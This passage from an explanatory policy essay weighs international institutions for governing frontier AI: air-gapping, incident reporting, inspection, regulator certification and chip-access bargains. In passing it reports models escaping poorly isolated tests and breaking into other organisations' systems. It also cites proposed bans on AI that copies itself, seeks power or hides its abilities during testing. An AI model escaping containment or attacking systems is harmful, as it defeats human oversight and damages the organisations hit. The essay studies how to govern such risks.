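The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered artificial neural networks, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes their three requests:

1. Organisations that develop, test or deploy models capable of hacking should adopt strong containment immediately. They should start by "air-gapping" the models, which means cutting them off from outside networks, including the internet.
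2. Governments and experts should help establish an international body to standardise safer ways of giving these models outside access. It would also keep a record of containment failures.
3. Security incidents involving a containment failure "must be reported to the body and eventually made public".

CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the scientists argue voluntary commitments are not enough. Their main evidence is that several companies admitted that their models had escaped from poorly isolated tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The letter, quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, describes some of these failures as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". The companies already had strong commercial reasons to take such precautions, so another promise to take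 them is harder to trust.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are not evidence of a threat to human existence. That view is compatible with much of the letter, because air gaps and incident reports are remedies for bad engineering. But it weakens the case for a new international institution, since companies and national regulators might be able to fix ordinary engineering failures themselves. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had already told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

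The letter cannot give the proposed body any legal power over developers, as the Arabic news site Arab48 points out. Each government would have to require its own developers to report.

### Assessment, testing and inspection

An international body that only assesses evidence needs very little from states. The UN General Assembly created one in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write reports that inform policy without prescribing it. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* compares it to the UN's climate panel. The AI panel needs good experts and enough independence for rival governments to believe them.

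The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel could therefore start work without the consent of the country where most leading developers are based. But it cannot demand anything from those developers, including the transcripts OpenAI showed METR.

Shared testing requires more cooperation. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes, later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States and Britain belong to it, but China does not. Its first joint test used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, so the institutes did not need the developer's permission. For an unreleased model, they depend on whatever access a member can obtain. Another member's government can cut off that access, as the White House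 briefly did to Britain's AISI in autumn 2026.

For the network's tests to bind anyone, at least one member would need a legal right to examine each model, and the others would have to accept its results. Governments would also have to refuse models that failed, including their own country's best ones.

Enforcing a verified limit, such as a cap on the size of training runs, requires an inspectorate. The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the country's records. If material is missing, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

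AI has no close equivalent to plutonium. Inspectors could count advanced chips, and the largest data centres use too much electricity to hide easily. But an inspector who counted 100,000 chips would not know whether the developer was using them to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. To find out, the inspector would need the developer's records, or chips that reliably logged their own use. Copying an existing model's weights is also far easier than making more plutonium.

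The IAEA is also a poor precedent for binding rivals. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, from the inspections it requires of other members, and both countries can veto Security Council sanctions. Even a weak state can escape the treaty's limits, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

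A better precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites directly, without an international agency. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. Rivals can therefore accept intrusive checks for a long time, but missiles are much easier to identify than training runs.

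### Certifying national regulators

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed putting trade pressure behind international standards. Their scheme would work in four steps:

1. States found an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's regulation meets them. It certifies countries, not companies or models.
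3. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from an uncertified country.
4. Members can also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to that country. The organisation could make both trade restrictions a condition of certification.

Aviation already has a similar system. The US aviation regulator assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. It downgraded Mexico in 2021, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding new flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. The restriction gave Mexico's government a reason to fix its regulator, and no American inspector had to supervise each Mexican airline.

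The countries with the largest markets would have to agree first, because losing access to a small market costs an outsider little. Suppose a country gains €60 billion a year by letting its developers ignore the standards. If a complete import ban would cost it €100 billion, it would do better to seek certification. But if members that buy half of the affected goods refuse to apply the ban, the cost falls to €50 billion and the country stays out.

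Members would be tempted to refuse to ban imports, because each would lose useful goods and would prefer that the others made the sacrifice. Enforcing the ban is therefore another restraint game. Making enforcement a condition of certification is a sensible response, because a member that kept trading could lose its own access to the others' markets. But the others would have to be willing to cut that member off too, and few countries could bear to lose trade with the United States or China.

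The organisation could verify many things about a regulator, such as its laws, staff, budget and inspection records. It could interview officials and ask to see the file on a particular model. It would have more difficulty verifying that the regulator had inspected every large training run, or that the country had no secret ones.

A country could evade the scheme by creating a regulator that looked respectable but approved everything. It could also call a dangerous project military, since the proposal covers only civilian AI. Customs officers cannot see whether a factory used an unapproved model to design a washing machine. A ban on every product that AI might have influenced would stop most trade, while a ban on AI services alone would put much less pressure on the country.

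### Access to chips in return for regulation

Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, proposed a more targeted penalty in a 2025 paper on four possible institutions for frontier AI. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor and certify each country's AI regulation. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips.

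Far fewer governments would have to agree first, because Nvidia in the United States relies on TSMC in Taiwan, which uses machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. Those three governments could start the arrangement, though they would also want Japan and South Korea to join, since both supply other important equipment and parts. An agreement could build on existing American export controls.

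Unlike today's controls, it would also offer access to chips to countries that regulated their developers well enough, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises help with civilian nuclear power to countries that give up nuclear weapons. A government that wants data centres but has no chip industry would have a strong reason to accept this bargain.

The agency could check sales records and visit data centres to verify that the chips were where their owner said. Belfield's domestic regulations could require data centres to report how they used the chips. Without accurate reports, the agency could confirm where the chips were but not what they were used for.

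A country could evade the agreement by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Both problems already exist. The Straits Times mentions scrutiny of alleged smuggling of high-end chips in November 2026, and the US Commerce Department tightened its rules that month to cover overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese users. A certified country that hosted foreign customers would therefore have to check who they were.

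The country could also make its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip it could buy with a licence, as it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right, the threat to withhold chips has force for now but weakens as Chinese chips improve. The controls also give China a reason to improve its chips faster.

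Washington would also have to change its aims. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but Belfield's bargain would require the United States to sell China better chips if China passed the agency's assessment. The agreement also gives other members little leverage over the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold chips and machines if American regulation lost its certificate, but Taiwan relies on American military support and would be very unlikely to try. The design could bind many countries that want to enter frontier AI, but it has much less force against the United States and China, which lead the field.

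### Where governments stand

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including 10 Nobel Prize winners, called for international "red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. Their statement did not specify the limits, but an earlier one had called for a ban on AI systems that copy themselves, seek power, launch cyberattacks autonomously or hide their abilities during tests. Transformer reports that senior Chinese scientists signed both. Scientists in rival countries can therefore agree on fairly specific dangers, but they cannot commit their governments. No enforceable international agreement on red lines was in force by early December 2026.

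Several governments have backed weaker forms of cooperation. In September 2026, 21 countries and the EU issued a joint statement on AI, but it is not a treaty and puts no legal duty on developers. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate the testing and release of models and handle incident reports, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot legally bind them.

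In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a different organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China suggested basing in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The proposal promised wider access to the technology and more coordinated rules, which appeals to countries without frontier developers. It did not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories. If China and the United States each led a rival organisation, a country that failed one group's assessment could turn to the other, which would undermine any certification scheme.

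The two powers have also started to talk directly. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that their first AI dialogue took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *Urgent* (2026), and the White House gave similar accounts of the deal. Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

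*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what China and the United States could settle in their next exchange. They could define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if one side failed to report. An agreed consequence for failing to report would come closest to a binding rule, but neither government has announced one.

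Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI launch major military operations by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how this would work. The two governments had set the follow-up AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, but it is unconfirmed whether it took place.

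### Chatham House's case against binding agreements

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that present politics make binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible". The United States can regulate its own companies, so it has little reason to let an international agreement constrain them. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Smaller powers mostly want investment and access to the technology, and fear losing both if they regulate strictly.

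Chatham House considers international institutions too weak to overcome these obstacles. The UN usually works by consensus, which lets reluctant states weaken a text until they can accept it. Governments and international bodies also have far less money and expertise than AI companies. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, while industry estimates put the largest data-centre companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026 alone. Governments must also agree on the evidence about a model before they can agree on whether someone has broken a rule about it.

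Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution is similarly sceptical about a US-Chinese deal. He told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made talks easier.

The obstacle to verification may not be permanent. A state that refuses to show inspectors its model weights might still let them count chips, and the missile treaty shows that rivals can exchange some military secrets when both gain from it. Better ways to check a training run without revealing the model would weaken China's objection, but they would not give Washington or Beijing a reason to want a limit.

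Chatham House thinks a crisis could supply that reason. Its hypothetical examples are AI failures freezing financial markets, an autonomous weapon provoking a deadly response, and a model showing that humans have less control than they thought. Governments might then consider inaction worse than an agreement. As precedents, it cites the international nuclear safety rules that followed the Chernobyl disaster and the stricter bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

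A crisis might also make agreement harder. If agents from one country damaged another's power grid, the victim might suspect an attack and speed up its own military AI. Chatham House accepts that crises do not reliably produce good rules, and wants governments to prepare institutions and technical methods beforehand. The attack on Hugging Face, a small test of Chatham House's theory, encouraged letters, voluntary promises and talks, but did not produce a binding international limit.

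### Agreements on incidents and containment

Even Chatham House accepts that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas. Incidents and containment are good candidates. A country gains little from letting its AI agents escape, since they may attack its own companies first, as OpenAI's agents did. Better containment slows and inconveniences developers somewhat, but much less than a long halt to training would.

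Telling a rival that an AI has escaped can also serve a country's own interests. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. A prompt warning could help the victim disconnect the affected systems and could make retaliation less likely.

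Suppose the victim has a probability d of tracing the agents to their country of origin. Being mistaken for an attacker would do that country harm R, and admitting the accident would do it harm E through embarrassment and lost secrets. If a warning reliably prevents the mistake, the country does better to warn the victim when d × R is greater than E. If R is 10 and E is 2, it should warn the victim when the chance of being traced is above 20 percent. The victim's likely response replaces the penalty that an international body would otherwise have to impose. If the victim probably cannot trace the agents, this incentive disappears.

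During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement. In 1972 they adopted rules to stop their warships and aircraft from manoeuvring dangerously near each other. The agreement suited both sides because a collision could have started a conflict neither wanted. It did not limit the size of either navy. Naval officers met regularly to discuss complaints. But a captain could usually see which ship had broken the rules, while an AI developer can hide an escape that the victim has not noticed.

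Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which requires a country to warn others when an accident could send significant radiation across borders. The Soviet Union joined, although it had initially kept the disaster quiet. Governments adopted the convention without first agreeing on which reactors countries could build.

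Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales who signed the October letter, compares the proposed body's work to the study of aviation accidents. Crash investigators share their findings so that the whole industry can learn from them, but countries keep their own aviation regulators. According to Arab48, Walsh told the Australian broadcaster ABC that international reporting would not require countries to share one regulatory system. That makes the scientists' proposal much easier to accept than a global licensing authority.

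A technical body could define what counts as a containment failure, design a common format for reporting one, and compare incidents that no single company or government would see together. It could also turn a successful precaution, such as a safer way to connect a model to the internet, into a standard. States might accept such a body because it would have no power over how large or capable their models became.

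Governments would still control what the body learned. It would hear about a hidden failure at a Chinese or American developer only if that developer's government required the developer to report it. Both governments would probably exempt their military projects.
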